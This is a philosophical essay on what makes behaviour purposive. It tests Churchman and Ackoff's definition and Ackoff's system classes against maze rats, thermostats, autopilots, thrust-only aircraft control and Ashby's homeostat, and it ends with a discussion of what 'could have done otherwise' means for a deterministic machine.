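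He adds that one can give each kind of act a probability of production. Suppose the rat reaches the food on 18 of 20 left turns, 14 of 20 right turns, and none of the 20 occasions when it sits still. The probabilities are then 0.9, 0.7 and 0. Both turns belong to the functional class of ways to reach the food, but sitting still does not.

### What the repair costs

In Singer's strict relation, the probability of the product without the producer is zero. Potential production drops this requirement, so the observer needs another way to exclude irrelevant acts. The rat may twitch its whiskers before some of its meals, and an observer who only counted the acts that preceded meals would put the twitch in the same class as the turns. To exclude the twitch, the observer has to show that the rat would have eaten without it, and they cannot show this from a record of what happened. Churchman holds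 that functional classes make sense only within a cause-effect model, which is much more than the inputs and outputs that Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to work with.

The verdict also depends on how the observer sorts things into kinds, and the definition doesn't favour one grouping over another. Miettinen holds that the gonads of mules have the function of reproduction even though they always fail at it. Under Churchman's rule, a thing is a potential producer only if some things of the same structure have produced the product. Mule gonads are therefore potential producers of offspring if the observer groups them with those of horses and donkeys, but not if the observer treats them as a separate kind.

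The definition also sets no minimum probability. If a rat scrambled over the maze wall to the food once in 500 trials, scrambling is, by the definition, another means of reaching it, even though that one success may have been luck. Ranked by Churchman's probabilities, scrambling would come last but would still count as a means.

These difficulties are manageable for an experimenter who can repeat trials, since choosing kinds and estimating probabilities are ordinary parts of experimental work. They are greater for anyone who wants to classify a single act that will not be repeated.

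### Four requirements an observer can check

With potential production in place, an observer can apply the definition as four requirements. Each excludes a case that would pass without it.

1. One individual can perform all the acts. Imagine three clockwork mice, one built to turn left, one to go straight on and one to turn right. They reach the food box by different acts in the same maze, but each mouse has only its own route.
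2. All the acts are open to the individual in one environment. The stone on the hillside reaches the valley by one path on a clear slope and by another if it glances off a boulder, but it has only one path in each setting.
3. At least two of the acts differ in structure. Otherwise a clockwork mouse that turns left on Monday and left again on Tuesday would pass, because it has performed two acts.
4. The acts share a product. A lamp with a loose wire flickers while nothing around it changes, but its being on and its being off need have no result in common.

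The requirement of one individual depends on what the observer counts as an individual. Someone could screw the three clockwork mice to a board and call them one machine. An ant colony in which each ant keeps to its own trail is a more serious case, because the colony has several routes to the food but each ant has only one. It may be right to call the colony purposive and the ants nonpurposive, but the observer has to choose the unit before applying the definition.

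Whether two acts "differ in structure" also depends on how finely they are described. No two left turns are the same to the millimetre, so measured precisely enough, the clockwork mouse performs a different act every day. Under a description as coarse as "ran along a corridor", the rat performs only one. A sensible rule is to describe the environment as finely as the act. If a millimetre's difference in the mouse's path counts, so does a slightly looser spring or a grain of sand on the floor, and the mouse no longer has two acts in one environment. At a coarser level, it has only one act. The mouse therefore fails the definition at either level, but the rat meets it when act and environment are described at the level of corridors. Whether the rat would still meet it if the observer also described its brain in full detail is a question about determinism and choice.

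The checklist also excludes some cases that look purposive. If the experimenter blocks two of the three corridors, a hungry rat that runs down the remaining one has no alternative, so its run fails the test. Yet the rat seems to be seeking the food as much as before. Churchman and Ackoff's definition can allow for this only by making "purposive" relative to an environment, so that the rat is purposive about food in the open maze but not in the blocked one. An experimenter who finds a single route should therefore open others before concluding anything about the rat.

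### Ranking the means

In the stove example, the ability to produce several settings is enough to make the cook purposive. In his formal version, Churchman also requires that the members of a teleological class be ordered from less to more effective, and that this order depend partly on the individual who can produce them.

For a single end, the probabilities supply the order. When there are several ends, Churchman suggests giving each a weight and building the measure from the products of weights and probabilities. The natural way to do this is to add the products up. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that act *i* produces end *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that end, the effectiveness of act *i* is

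*E*ᵢ = *w*₁*p*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*p*ᵢ₂ + …

Suppose a cook has two ends: that the water boils within ten minutes and that it does not boil over. At position 7, the water boils in time with probability 0.6 and does not boil over with probability 0.95. At position 9, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.5. A hurried cook gives boiling in time a weight of 0.8 and avoiding a spill 0.2, while a tidy cook gives them 0.3 and 0.7.

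| | Position 7 | Position 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried cook | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Tidy cook | 0.845 | 0.635 |

The stove and the probabilities are the same for both cooks, but the order of the two positions is reversed from one cook to the other. This is why Churchman insists that the weights depend on some property of the individual. But he requires only that the order exist, not that the individual follow it. A hurried cook who always chose position 7 would still meet his definition.

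### Whether the weights are intentions

Churchman calls the weights "intentions", "utilities" and "values". Taylor had argued that a purpose requires a desire, and a weight looks very much like a desire expressed as a number. If an observer has to know what the cook wants before applying the definition, it is no longer a definition in terms of behaviour.

The difficulty does not arise when there is only one end, because its weight multiplies every act's probability by the same number, and any positive weight gives the same order. An experimenter can therefore rank the rat's routes to food without knowing how much the rat wants it.

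Ackoff later proposed measuring the weights of several ends from behaviour. He defined the relative value of an outcome as the probability that a system will produce that outcome when it could obtain any of the possible outcomes with certainty. If food is always on the left and water always on the right, and the rat goes to the food on 70 runs out of 100, food has a relative value of 0.7 and water 0.3.

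The experimenter can then test these numbers by making food appear on only three visits in ten, while the water remains certain. The effectiveness of the left turn falls to 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, against 0.3 for the right turn. If the rat chooses by effectiveness, it should now favour the water.

Ackoff's measure gives poor weights for an animal that chooses consistently. If a rat always takes the food when food and water are both certain, food gets a value of 1 and water gets 0. Churchman's formula would then rank a one-in-a-thousand chance of food above certain water, though a thirsty rat might choose the water. The problem is that the measure reflects how regularly the rat chooses food, not how strongly it prefers it. A better method, which still derives the weights from behaviour, would be to keep the water certain and lower the chance of food until the rat runs to each side equally often.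 If this happens when food appears on one visit in five, food weighs five times as much as water.

The rat must also have learned where things are. A rat that has never found the water will not run to it, however thirsty it is, and Taylor would say that it lacks a belief. The experimenter can avoid the word "belief" by letting every rat visit both sides equally often before counting its choices, but this controls for what the rat has learned and does not explain it.

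This procedure fits Singer's position as Miettinen describes it. For Singer, functional characteristics are the same thing as publicly observable phenomena, and neither the analyst, the object under study, its maker nor its user has special authority over them. A cook's statement about what the water was for is therefore evidence, but it is not conclusive. Likewise, a torpedo's makers cannot settle what it pursues by saying what they built it for, though Jonas would disagree. On this reading, the definition again includes intentions, but as quantities that an experimenter estimates from choices rather than as the private idea that James attributed to Romeo.

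A roulette wheel is a problem for that solution because it seems to meet all four requirements, although Rosenblueth and colleagues chose it as a clear case of a machine without a purpose. The ball can land in any of 18 red pockets, and each of these landings pays everyone who bet on red. The landings differ in structure, while the table and the bets stay the same. The fact that a croupier spins the wheel does not exclude it, since a producer need only be necessary for its product.

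If weights are just frequencies of choice, a roulette wheel with 37 pockets gives a red payout a value of 18/37, so Churchman could not reply that the wheel gives no weight to paying red. Ackoff avoids this result by defining relative value only for systems that are purposeful in his 1971 sense, which can choose among ends. But an observer would then have to know that something chooses before measuring what it values, so the measurement could not show whether the wheel chooses.

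If someone fills in a red pocket, the wheel comes up red less often, whereas a rat with one corridor bricked up takes another and eats about as often as before. But an experimenter discovers this difference by changing the environment, which Churchman and Ackoff's definition holds fixed.

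## Why thermostats and autopilots are classed as regulators

Unlike the roulette wheel, a thermostat produces the same result when its surroundings change, but its action changes only when the temperature does. Engineers call a device a regulator if it holds some quantity steady by counteracting disturbances. By Churchman and Ackoff's definition, a regulator can be quick and reliable without being purposive.

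### One act for each circumstance

A simple thermostat runs the furnace whenever the room is below 20 °C and stops it whenever the room is above. (Real thermostats have some slack around the setting, where the furnace may be either on or off.) It meets three of the four requirements: it is one individual, running a furnace differs in structure from leaving it off, and both acts help to keep the room near 20 °C. It fails the fourth because it can never produce both acts in the same environment. At 17 °C it can only run the furnace, and at 23 °C it can only leave the furnace off.

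A week's record of the thermostat resembles a week's record of the rat, since each contains two different acts and one outcome. To see the difference, an observer has to sort each record by circumstances. The furnace always runs below 20 °C and is always idle above it, whereas the rat sometimes turns left and sometimes right in the same circumstances, with every corridor open and food in the box.

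An autopilot has many more acts at its disposal. Suppose one holds an aircraft's heading by the rule

*δ* = 0.5*e* − 2*r*

Here *e* is the heading error (how many degrees the aircraft still has to turn right), *r* is the rate at which it is already turning right, in degrees per second, and *δ* is the rudder angle, positive to the right. Real aircraft turn mainly by banking, but using a rudder simplifies the arithmetic. The first term steers the aircraft towards the desired heading, and the second damps the turn.

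| Heading error *e* | Turn rate *r* | Rudder angle *δ* |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0 | 5° right |
| 10° | 1.5° per second | 2° right |
| 4° | 1.5° per second | 1° left |

In the last row, the aircraft still has 4° to go to the right, but the rudder is already over to the left because the aircraft is turning fast enough to overshoot. The rule produces this correction, which a pilot watching might well call anticipation, by assigning exactly one rudder angle to each combination of error and turn rate. The same combination always produces the same angle, so the autopilot fails the definition for the same reason as the thermostat, even though it has thousands of rudder angles and the thermostat has only two acts.

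The first two rows could mislead an observer who recorded only headings. The error is 10° in both, but the rudder goes to 5° in one and 2° in the other, so the autopilot seems to have two possible acts in the same circumstances. Recording the turn rate as well shows that the circumstances differ.

### Ackoff's classes of 1971

In 1971, Ackoff built a whole classification around the difference between one fixed reaction and several possible ones. He began with what brings an event about. A reaction is an event in a system for which some other event is sufficient, as moving a switch is sufficient to start a motor. For a response, the other event is necessary but not sufficient, so the system itself contributes something. Someone who turns on a lamp at dusk responds to the darkness, but the lamp only reacts to the switch. He keeps "act" for a third kind of event, one that no change in the environment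 is either necessary or sufficient to bring about. Much human behaviour is of this kind, and he thought that a computer running its own program could also show it. (Below, "act" keeps its ordinary, wider meaning.)

He then asked whether events determine each system's behaviour or the system chooses it, and whether the outcome is fixed, determined by events, or chosen.

| Type of system | Behaviour | Outcome | Ackoff's examples |
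|---|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | varies, but determined | fixed | heating system, humidistat, voltage regulator, compass |
| Goal-seeking | varies, and chosen | fixed | electronic maze-solving rat, systems with automatic pilots |
| Multi-goal-seeking and purposive | varies, and chosen | varies, but determined | computer programmed to play several games |
| Purposeful | varies, and chosen | varies, and chosen | human beings |

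A state-maintaining system has only one reaction to any one event, but it reacts differently to different events to produce the same state. A heating system, for example, turns on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Ackoff allows that such a system has the function of keeping the state steady, because it can produce that state in different ways under different conditions. A goal-seeking system can respond in different ways even under the same conditions, varying its response until it produces a particular outcome. The 1950 boundary between nonpurposive and purposive behaviour therefore falls roughly between the first two rows of the table.

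The lower rows concern the choice of ends. The starting state of a multi-goal-seeking system determines which goal it pursues. If the goals share a property, the system is also purposive in Ackoff's 1971 sense. His example is a computer that plays whichever game somebody instructs it to play, with winning as the shared property. A purposeful system also selects its ends, and so "displays will". Within this class he placed ideal-seeking systems, which reach one goal and then pursue another that is closer to an unattainable ideal. Scientists do this when they reduce errors of observation that they can never eliminate.

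The compass is an odd member of the first class. Ackoff had earlier used it as an example of a static system, one to which no events occur, because it virtually always points to the magnetic pole. He then calls it state-maintaining because it points there in many different environments. It does fit the definition, since the needle swings right relative to the case when someone turns the case left, and left when someone turns it right. But Bedau's marble in its bowl fits in the same way. The class therefore groups the thermostat with objects that have no controller and no energy source of their own, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had been careful to separate from it. This does no harm if the only question is whether a system has alternatives, because none of these has any.

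The table has no row for systems whose behaviour is determined but whose outcome varies. Many heating systems are like this, with a clock that sets them to keep a house at 20 °C by day and 16 °C by night. Ackoff lets the outcome vary only in systems that already choose their means. He presumably thought of the classes as steps, each adding something to the one before, but a machine can have a changing goal without any choice of how to reach it.

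Ackoff also held that state-maintaining systems adapt but cannot learn, because a system that cannot choose its behaviour cannot improve it. This seems too strong. A thermostat can record how long the house takes to warm up and use the record to start the furnace earlier on cold mornings. It improves with experience even though the clock, the temperature and the record determine everything it does.

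### The autopilot in the wrong row

The table puts the heating system in one class and systems with automatic pilots in another. Under the 1950 definition, both devices are nonpurposive, as the rudder angles show. Ackoff states his view of autopilots in one sentence, without an argument, so it has to be tested against his own definitions.

An autopilot that works by the rule above is state-maintaining rather than goal-seeking. Under that rule, an error of 10° and a turn rate of zero are sufficient for a rudder angle of 5°. An event for which something else is sufficient is a reaction, and a system that only reacts, always towards the same state, is state-maintaining. In defining a goal-seeking system, Ackoff adds that a state which deterministically causes a reaction cannot cause different reactions in the same environment.

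A more elaborate autopilot supports his argument better. Suppose the left engine is weak, so the nose pulls steadily to the left and flying straight takes 3° of right rudder. Under the simple rule, the aircraft settles 6° to the left of its intended heading, where 0.5 × 6° gives the 3° it needs. Engineers correct this by adding a term that grows with the accumulated error, for example 0.05 times the total in degree-seconds. After two seconds at an error of about 6°, the total is 12 and the rudder has moved from 3° to about 3.6°. The autopilot keeps adjusting the rudder until the heading error is gone and the added term supplies the whole 3°.

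This fits the wording about goal-seeking rather well, because the autopilot changes what it does while the air stays the same and the error is still about 6°, and it keeps adjusting until it produces a particular outcome. But 3.6° of rudder is hardly a different means from 3°, and the accumulated total, which is also a state of the autopilot, has changed. Ackoff's definition of a state-maintaining system covers reactions to internal as well as external events, so a change in the total is one more event to which this autopilot has a single reaction.

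He may instead have used "systems with" automatic pilots to mean an aircraft together with its crew, who can switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. That system has alternatives, but so does a house whose occupants can turn off the thermostat and light a fire, and he did not call the heated house goal-seeking.

The most likely explanation is that he used the term more loosely than he had defined it. In *Reflections on Systems and their Models*, Ackoff and Gharajedaghi (1996) call a system goal-seeking if it behaves differently in different environments but produces the same outcome in all of them, and they give servomechanisms as examples. Autopilots and thermostats both meet this definition. It drops the requirement of an unchanging environment, which removes the boundary between goal-seeking and state-maintaining systems.

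How much this matters depends on what the definitions are for. Ackoff wanted to formalise the system of concepts in *On Purposeful Systems* further, while Emery, his co-author, later described the book as scaffolding. On Emery's view, a term's meaning can shift once the term has served its purpose, but anyone using the term to classify machines needs its meaning to stay fixed. Under the stricter definitions of both 1950 and 1971, the heading-hold autopilot is in the same class as the thermostat.

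### Landing on engine thrust

An aircraft that can land in two different ways is harder to classify. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and the aircraft lost all its hydraulics, leaving the crew with only the throttles of the two wing engines for control. They learned to steer well enough to reach the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft crashed on the runway, but many on board survived. Burcham, Maine and colleagues (1996), in *Development and Flight Evaluation of an Emergency Digital Flight Control System*, list this accident among more than ten in which crews used the throttles this way or could have tried to. NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center wanted to know whether a computer could control an aircraft with the throttles better than a crew could.

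On the F-15 fighter that the engineers used, a right turn by thrust alone goes as follows.

1. The left engine gets more thrust than the right one. The engines take about a second to respond.
2. The nose swings to the right, and over about two seconds the aircraft begins to move partly sideways through the air.
3. Because of the shape of most aircraft, this sideslip makes them roll, so the F-15 banks to the right. At 170 knots, the largest possible difference in thrust rolls it at about 15° per second.
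4. The banked aircraft turns.

Climbing is slower because more thrust on both engines first raises the speed, and over about 15 seconds the extra speed raises lift above the aircraft's weight, so the flight path rises. If nobody intervenes, the aircraft then repeatedly climbs and slows, then descends and speeds up, with each cycle lasting roughly a minute. Burcham and colleagues judged that a pilot working the throttles by hand was extremely unlikely to land safely on a runway, because the engines respond slowly and weakly and these oscillations are hard to damp.

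Maine, Burken and colleagues describe rules that control both the flight path and the angle of bank through the throttles alone. The pilot sets the wanted flight path with thumbwheels, and a computer compares this with readings from the aircraft's sensors and moves the throttles. According to *Flight testing a propulsion-controlled aircraft emergency flight control system*, an F-15 flew with all its control surfaces locked. The 36 test flights included actual landings and recoveries from a 90° bank in a 20° dive.

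On 29 August 1995, NASA pilot Gordon Fullerton landed an MD-11 airliner in the same way. The aviation journalist Warwick reports that Fullerton used the ordinary autopilot knobs. The vertical-speed knob changed the thrust of the wing engines together, and the heading knob changed the difference in thrust between them. Kolano, who also covered the tests, adds that the hardware was standard and the engineers had modified only the software in one flight-control computer and the engine controls.

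The MD-11's thrust program by itself is another regulator. For a given flight path, knob setting and set of readings, it has one thrust command, just as the heading-hold autopilot has one rudder angle. This is true even though the MD-11 seems at first to have something the thermostat lacks, since moving a rudder and speeding up one engine are very different in structure and both can bring an aircraft to the same heading.

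The aircraft contains both programs, and how each comes into use matters. The MD-11 was undamaged on the day of the test, so it could have been landed either way in the same air and on the same runway. Fullerton could have used either method, so thrust was a second means for him. The aircraft steered by thrust because somebody had engaged that mode, and while the mode was engaged it had no other way to steer. Engineers could make the computer switch to thrust whenever the control surfaces failed, but then the failure would determine the method, and the machine would simply have a second reaction to a different circumstance.

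Churchman and Ackoff's 1950 definition has a loophole because it holds the environment fixed but not the condition of the individual. Suppose an aircraft with automatic switching lands by its control surfaces on Monday and, after they have jammed, by thrust on Tuesday, in identical weather. The jammed surfaces are part of the aircraft, so on a literal reading it has reached one outcome by two structurally different acts in one environment. Yet it never had two ways to land at once, because its program did not allow thrust alone on Monday and its surfaces would not move on Tuesday. The 1971 definition of a state-maintaining system closes the loophole by counting a jam as an internal event with its own single reaction. The 1950 definition needs to add that the individual must be in the same condition when it performs either act.

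Even with that addition, a human crew can pass. In May 1974, a B-52H bomber lost the hydraulic fluid for its tail. The crew could still raise and lower the nose with the throttles and the airbrakes, and a different person worked each. They rehearsed an approach at 10,000 feet before trying to land at an air base near Dayton, Ohio. They had worked out how to use two different means to the same end, in the same damaged aircraft and the same conditions. The landing failed when the aircraft hit the ground on the downswing of its slow oscillation and the nose section broke off. All eight crew members were in that section, and they all walked away.

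A nonpurposive program landed safely where purposive pilots had earlier crashed, though in a different aircraft. The classification does not measure how well a pilot or program controls an aircraft. A regulator that responds to errors faster and more exactly than a person may do better at its single task.

After thrust-only control, NASA moved on to a control system that one of its engineers called the "next logical step". Lopez reports plans to use it for take-offs and landings by thrust vectoring alone, which means steering by changing the direction of the exhaust. Using more than one means of control at the same time would not make such a system purposive. It would still be a regulator if its rule divided the work between them in exactly one way for each state of the aircraft.

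### A difference of degree

A cybernetician might find this classification too sharp. The 1943 scheme put the target-seeking torpedo in the same broad class as the cat chasing a mouse, and distinguished them by how far ahead they predict. A longer rule with more inputs would make a machine somewhat more like the cat without moving it into a different class. Berrisford (2017), in *Ackoff’s ideas*, makes a similar case against the classes of 1971. He thinks a cybernetician such as Ashby would describe both state-maintaining and goal-seeking systems as having a fixed range of activities, some of them optional in goal-seeking systems.

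Berrisford's best argument concerns a person who turns on a lamp at dusk. He says the person compares the light available with the light needed for a task such as reading, and turns on the lamp if there is too little. A thermostat follows the same rule with temperature instead of brightness. On this account, what Ackoff calls choosing means consulting something stored inside, and the result is unpredictable only to an observer who cannot see what is stored. The autopilot's two rudder angles for the same 10° error looked like a choice for the same reason, until the record included the turn rate.

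If this is right, talk of rules and internal states could eventually replace talk of choice. Many philosophers hoped for something similar. Simon (1976) observes in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* that most writers on terms like "goal" and "purpose" had tried to show that science could do without them. He also quotes Ackoff and Emery's complaint that the lack of recent debate looked like "scholarly collusion in agreeing not to raise embarrassing questions".

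But Berrisford's rule for the lamp covers only whether to get more light, and the 1950 definition is about how. The reader at dusk could also light a candle or move to the window. The exact number of alternatives matters less than whether there is more than one, because a single option leaves nothing to choose between. An engineer can write down the whole rule for the thermostat or the heading-hold autopilot and confirm that it leaves only one option. Nobody has written down the reader's rule. If someone did, and it gave a single act for each complete state of the reader and the room, the reader would be a regulator too.

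## What alternatives mean for a deterministic machine

In a deterministic system, the complete state of the system and its surroundings allows only one thing to happen next. If the reader at dusk, the cook at the stove and the rat in the maze are deterministic, then for each of them a rule exists that gives one act for every complete state of the individual and its surroundings, whether or not anyone writes it down. So a deterministic individual has only one possible act once an observer holds both its condition and its environment fixed.

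Churchman and Ackoff's definition can be defended against this objection in two ways. One is to accept that nothing deterministic is purposive, but then nobody could say whether a rat is purposive until physicists had settled whether the world is deterministic. The other is to exclude part of the individual's internal condition from "the same circumstances". That looks more sensible, but the aircraft with jammed control surfaces showed why this condition can't be excluded entirely, so anyone who takes this approach must say which parts of it may vary.

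In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) considered a related dispute over whether living things are strictly determinate or can change spontaneously. He thought both sides could be right if they had different lists of variables in mind. Suppose a machine contains a switch that jumps between two positions, and an observer records everything except the switch. The machine behaves differently on different days, and nothing in the record explains the change. If the observer adds the switch to the record, the machine has only one course open to it at any moment. Ashby also proved the converse, that if an isolated determinate machine shows several characteristic forms of behaviour, some unrecorded part of it must be jumping between values.

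This explains how a deterministic machine can seem to have alternatives. It does not tell us when to count them as real ones.

### The thermostat at 20 °C

Suppose a thermostat starts the furnace when the room falls to 19 °C and stops it when the room reaches 21 °C. Engineers call the range in between a dead band. At 20 °C the furnace may be running, if the room has warmed from 19 °C, or idle, if it has cooled from 21 °C.

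An observer who ignores the thermostat's internal state will find that it meets all four of Churchman and Ackoff's requirements for purposive behaviour, including the one that a thermostat without a dead band fails. The furnace can be either on or off when the room is at 20 °C and the weather outside is the same, and either way the room is still between 19 and 21 °C a few minutes later. Engineers include this two-degree gap to stop the furnace from repeatedly switching on and off, but under these requirements it also makes the thermostat purposive.

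Ashby describes a living case with the same structure. After an injury that cuts the spinal cord, the bladder may come to empty itself automatically. It fills until its volume passes an upper limit. A nerve centre then becomes active, and the bladder empties to a lower limit. At any volume in between, the bladder may be filling or emptying, but these two possibilities hardly give the animal two means of keeping the volume within bounds.

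Recording whether the thermostat's contact is open or closed would leave one act for each state, but it is then hard to see why the observer may ignore the nerve cells in a rat. A better repair is to hold the room's recent history fixed as well as its present temperature. If the room is at 20 °C and has been warming from 19 °C, the furnace must be running. This excludes the thermostat without anyone opening its case. It does not obviously exclude the rat, since an experimenter who knows every run the rat has made may still be unable to predict its next corridor.

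### Ackoff's electronic rat

Ackoff has another way to exclude the thermostat, because his 1971 classification concerns events, which are changes. When the room falls to 19 °C, the fall is sufficient to start the furnace, so the start is a reaction. At 20 °C the furnace keeps running or stays off. Neither is a change, so the furnace does not have two reactions at that temperature.

Ackoff's example of a system that has a choice is an electronic rat that solves mazes. When it runs into a wall, it turns right. If it is still blocked, it goes the opposite way, and if that is blocked, it goes back the way it came. Ackoff calls this goal-seeking because the rat responds differently to the same event, a collision, until it gets out.

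Some part of the rat has to register how many collisions it has just had, or it would turn right every time. Once the observer records that count, each collision has exactly one result. In Ackoff's terms, the rat could be either choosing or reacting to its own changed state. A collision alone is not sufficient for a left turn, so the turn is a response, to which the rat contributes the count. But Ackoff also allows an internal event to cause a reaction. In this design, the count's change from one to two is such an event and is sufficient for the left turn, which would make the turn a reaction.

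His definition of an act has a similar problem, because it makes internal changes both necessary and sufficient. An act is therefore as fully determined as a reaction, but by causes inside the system, and under his definitions every act is also a reaction. We can keep the terms apart by reserving "reaction" for events with a sufficient cause outside the system. The three terms then distinguish events whose causes lie outside the system, partly inside it, or wholly inside it. This usefully separates a motor from a computer running its own program, but it does not show that either could have done anything else.

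The electronic rat also fails the 1950 definition for a simpler reason. It never has two successful means in the same circumstances. If it reaches a wall with both sides open and both ways lead to the exit, it always turns right. It goes left only when the right is blocked, and then turning right would not get it out. It therefore has only one route from any given starting point in a given maze. It is still goal-seeking in Ackoff's sense, because it can keep trying after a failure.

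Ackoff adds that a rat with a memory can go straight to the exit on later runs. Its first run includes the dead ends and its second does not, so it has left the same maze in two different ways. It meets the definition if the observer leaves out its memory, but not if the observer includes it. The same is true of the thermostat and its contact.

(Ackoff says that the rat can eventually solve any solvable maze. By the rule he gives, it can't. In a straight corridor closed at both ends, with a door halfway along one side, it would run from end to end past the door for ever, because it turns only when it hits a wall.)

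### What "could have done otherwise" can mean

Saying that a machine could have done otherwise may mean that chance determined its act. For example, a thermostat might start either an oil boiler or a wood-pellet stove when the room falls to 19 °C, depending on a Geiger counter's reading. If radioactive decay is truly random, this device has two structurally different acts with the same product, even when the observer holds its complete state fixed. It is therefore purposive on the strictest reading of the definition.

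If a printed list of coin tosses replaces the Geiger counter, and the device reads it line by line, the device becomes deterministic and loses its alternatives, but no ordinary record of its heating would reveal the change. Chance is therefore a poor basis for the distinction. The device has no more of a purpose with the Geiger counter than with the list, and in neither case would it respond to the boiler running out of oil by trying the stove.

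"Could have done otherwise" may instead mean that the individual would have acted differently if its internal state had been different but everything the observer counts as its circumstances had been the same. List (2014) makes this idea precise in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*. A history *h* assigns a complete physical state *h*(*t*) to each time *t*. The world is deterministic if any two possible histories that agree up to some time agree for ever. A mapping *σ* turns each physical state into a coarser one by leaving out detail. Two physical histories can differ from the start but have the same coarse states until they lead to different acts. The coarse history then branches, although no physical history does.

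For example, the device with the printed list has one history in which the next line calls for the boiler and another in which it calls for the stove. If *σ* removes the list, the two histories are the same until the room reaches 19 °C, and then one continues with oil and the other with wood pellets. List's model requires the coarse histories to agree over the whole past, so it would exclude the thermostat with a dead band for the reason already given. But it gives the device with the printed list two possible acts, which is more than we want.

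List was writing about people, and he recognises that a notion of possibility can be too permissive. He holds that an agent should be described at the level of detail used by our best theory of human agency. Outside the laboratory, he thinks, even everyday talk of beliefs and desires explains human behaviour better than neuroscience can. By the same standard, the best theory of a thermostat is presumably its wiring diagram, which includes the contact and any printed list, and so leaves the thermostat no alternatives. List accepts that scientific discoveries could force us to give up his view of people.

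Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a probabilistic model to argue that, on assumptions List is committed to, physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the level of the agent. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, accept that List's model is formally consistent but find it philosophically inadequate.

The most important objection for machines is that ignorance of the details cannot be our reason for leaving them out. Knowles (2025) argues this in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*: "Freedom is not contingent on ignorance." If it were, an observer could rightly call a thermostat purposive until they learned how it worked. Knowles would hold a person's external circumstances fixed and leave open some internal traits, such as desires and values, because of how excuses work. "Anyone would have done the same in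 those circumstances" can be a good excuse, but "anyone exactly like me would have done the same" never is. This is a good reason when we are deciding whether to blame someone, but we don't blame thermostats, so we need another reason for deciding what to leave out of a machine's description.

On one reading, a machine could have done otherwise if it would have done something else had its first act failed to produce the outcome. This differs from the older view, which List and Knowles both reject, that people can do otherwise if they would succeed in doing otherwise were they to try. In Knowles's counterexample, a hypnotist has stopped someone from wanting to go for a walk. That person would go if they wanted to, but they are not free to want it. The reading based on the outcome does not depend on what the individual might have wanted, and an experimenter can test whether it applies by making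 the first act fail.

If the radiators stop working, the thermostat at 19 °C starts the furnace and keeps it running however cold the room becomes. Its contact changes with the temperature, but it has no other act available when heating fails. The electronic rat's count, however, leads to another act because the last one failed. This difference is a reason to let the count vary when describing the rat's alternatives but to hold the thermostat's contact fixed, and it doesn't depend on how much the observer knows.

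### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that changes its own reactions when they fail. It has four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and its outcome is that all four magnets stay near the centre.

1. Each unit sends out a current proportional to how far its magnet has swung from the centre. These currents push the magnets of the other three units.
2. A stepping switch in each unit sets the direction and strength of such a push. The switch has 25 positions, and Ashby took the values for them from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.
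3. Under some combinations, the magnets settle at the centre and return there if someone pushes them aside. The switches then stay where they are.
4. Under other combinations, each magnet's movement drives the others further out. When a magnet has swung about 45°, a relay closes and that unit's switch starts to step from one position to the next.
5. The switch keeps stepping until a setting brings the magnet back. The relay then opens, and the machine keeps that setting.

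In one trial, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection, so that the current pushed the magnet away from the centre instead of back towards it. The magnet swung past the limit, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth brought the magnet back.

He also tested the machine with complications he had thought of only after building it. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a combination that made it stable. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new combination depended on the fibre.

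Ashby compares the homeostat with an autopilot connected in reverse to the ailerons, the surfaces that roll an aircraft. After a small disturbance, the autopilot keeps increasing the roll "to the very end". A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll passed the limit, its switches would step through new settings until one levelled the aircraft.

The homeostat is deterministic even though the values on its switches came from random numbers, because each switch steps through them in a fixed order. The positions of the four magnets and the four switches determine everything the machine does.

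The homeostat has real alternatives if the observer leaves the switch positions open. In the trial with a single unit, any setting that pushed the magnet back towards the centre would have worked, and the switch's starting position determined which came first. These settings may differ only in strength, whereas alternatives typically differ in character as well as in quantity, according to the glossary of the American Society for Cybernetics. With several units, two working combinations can also differ in the direction in which one magnet pushes another, which is a difference in structure.

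Ashby thought that animals adapt in the same way. He quotes the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that attaches itself to a surface by a tube. If an experimenter lets grains of carmine dye drift onto a *Stentor*, it bends aside. If the grains keep coming, it briefly reverses the current of water that carries them to its mouth, and then contracts into its tube. When it comes out and meets the grains again, it contracts at once. The grains and the other external conditions are the same as at the start, so the animal must have changed.

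The homeostat keeps any setting that holds the magnet inside the limit, even if that setting barely works and the next one would work much better. In Ashby's account of trial and error, a new trial is "only different" from the last one, and the process stops at the first trial that relieves the trouble. Stopping there does not disqualify the machine under Churchman's definition, which requires only that the means can be ranked.

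### Variation and selection on two routes

An animal can vary its behaviour without selecting what works. Suppose route A leads to food on 90% of attempts and route B on 60%, and an animal takes A on 70 trials out of 100. It succeeds on

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81

or 81% of trials. It clearly has two means to one end in one environment. But a clockwork mouse would do equally well if it had a cam, a shaped wheel that sends it down A seven times and then down B three times. The mouse meets the 1950 definition if the observer leaves out the position of the cam.

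Suppose the experimenter blocks route A. If the animal shifts to B on 95 of 100 trials, it succeeds on 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%, of trials. The mouse still takes B on only 30 trials and succeeds on 18%. An animal with a strong habit, which keeps to A on 95 trials, succeeds on 3%.

| | Trials on A while open | Success | Trials on A when blocked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal that shifts | 70 | 81% | 5 | 57% |
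| Clockwork mouse | 70 | 81% | 70 | 18% |
| Animal with a habit | 95 | 88.5% | 95 | 3% |

While both routes are open, the animal with the habit does best, and the animal that shifts does no better than clockwork. Success in a constant environment therefore does not show whether an animal is selecting its route. The animal that shifts may still try route A a few times after the experimenter blocks that route, because it has to find out that the route is closed.

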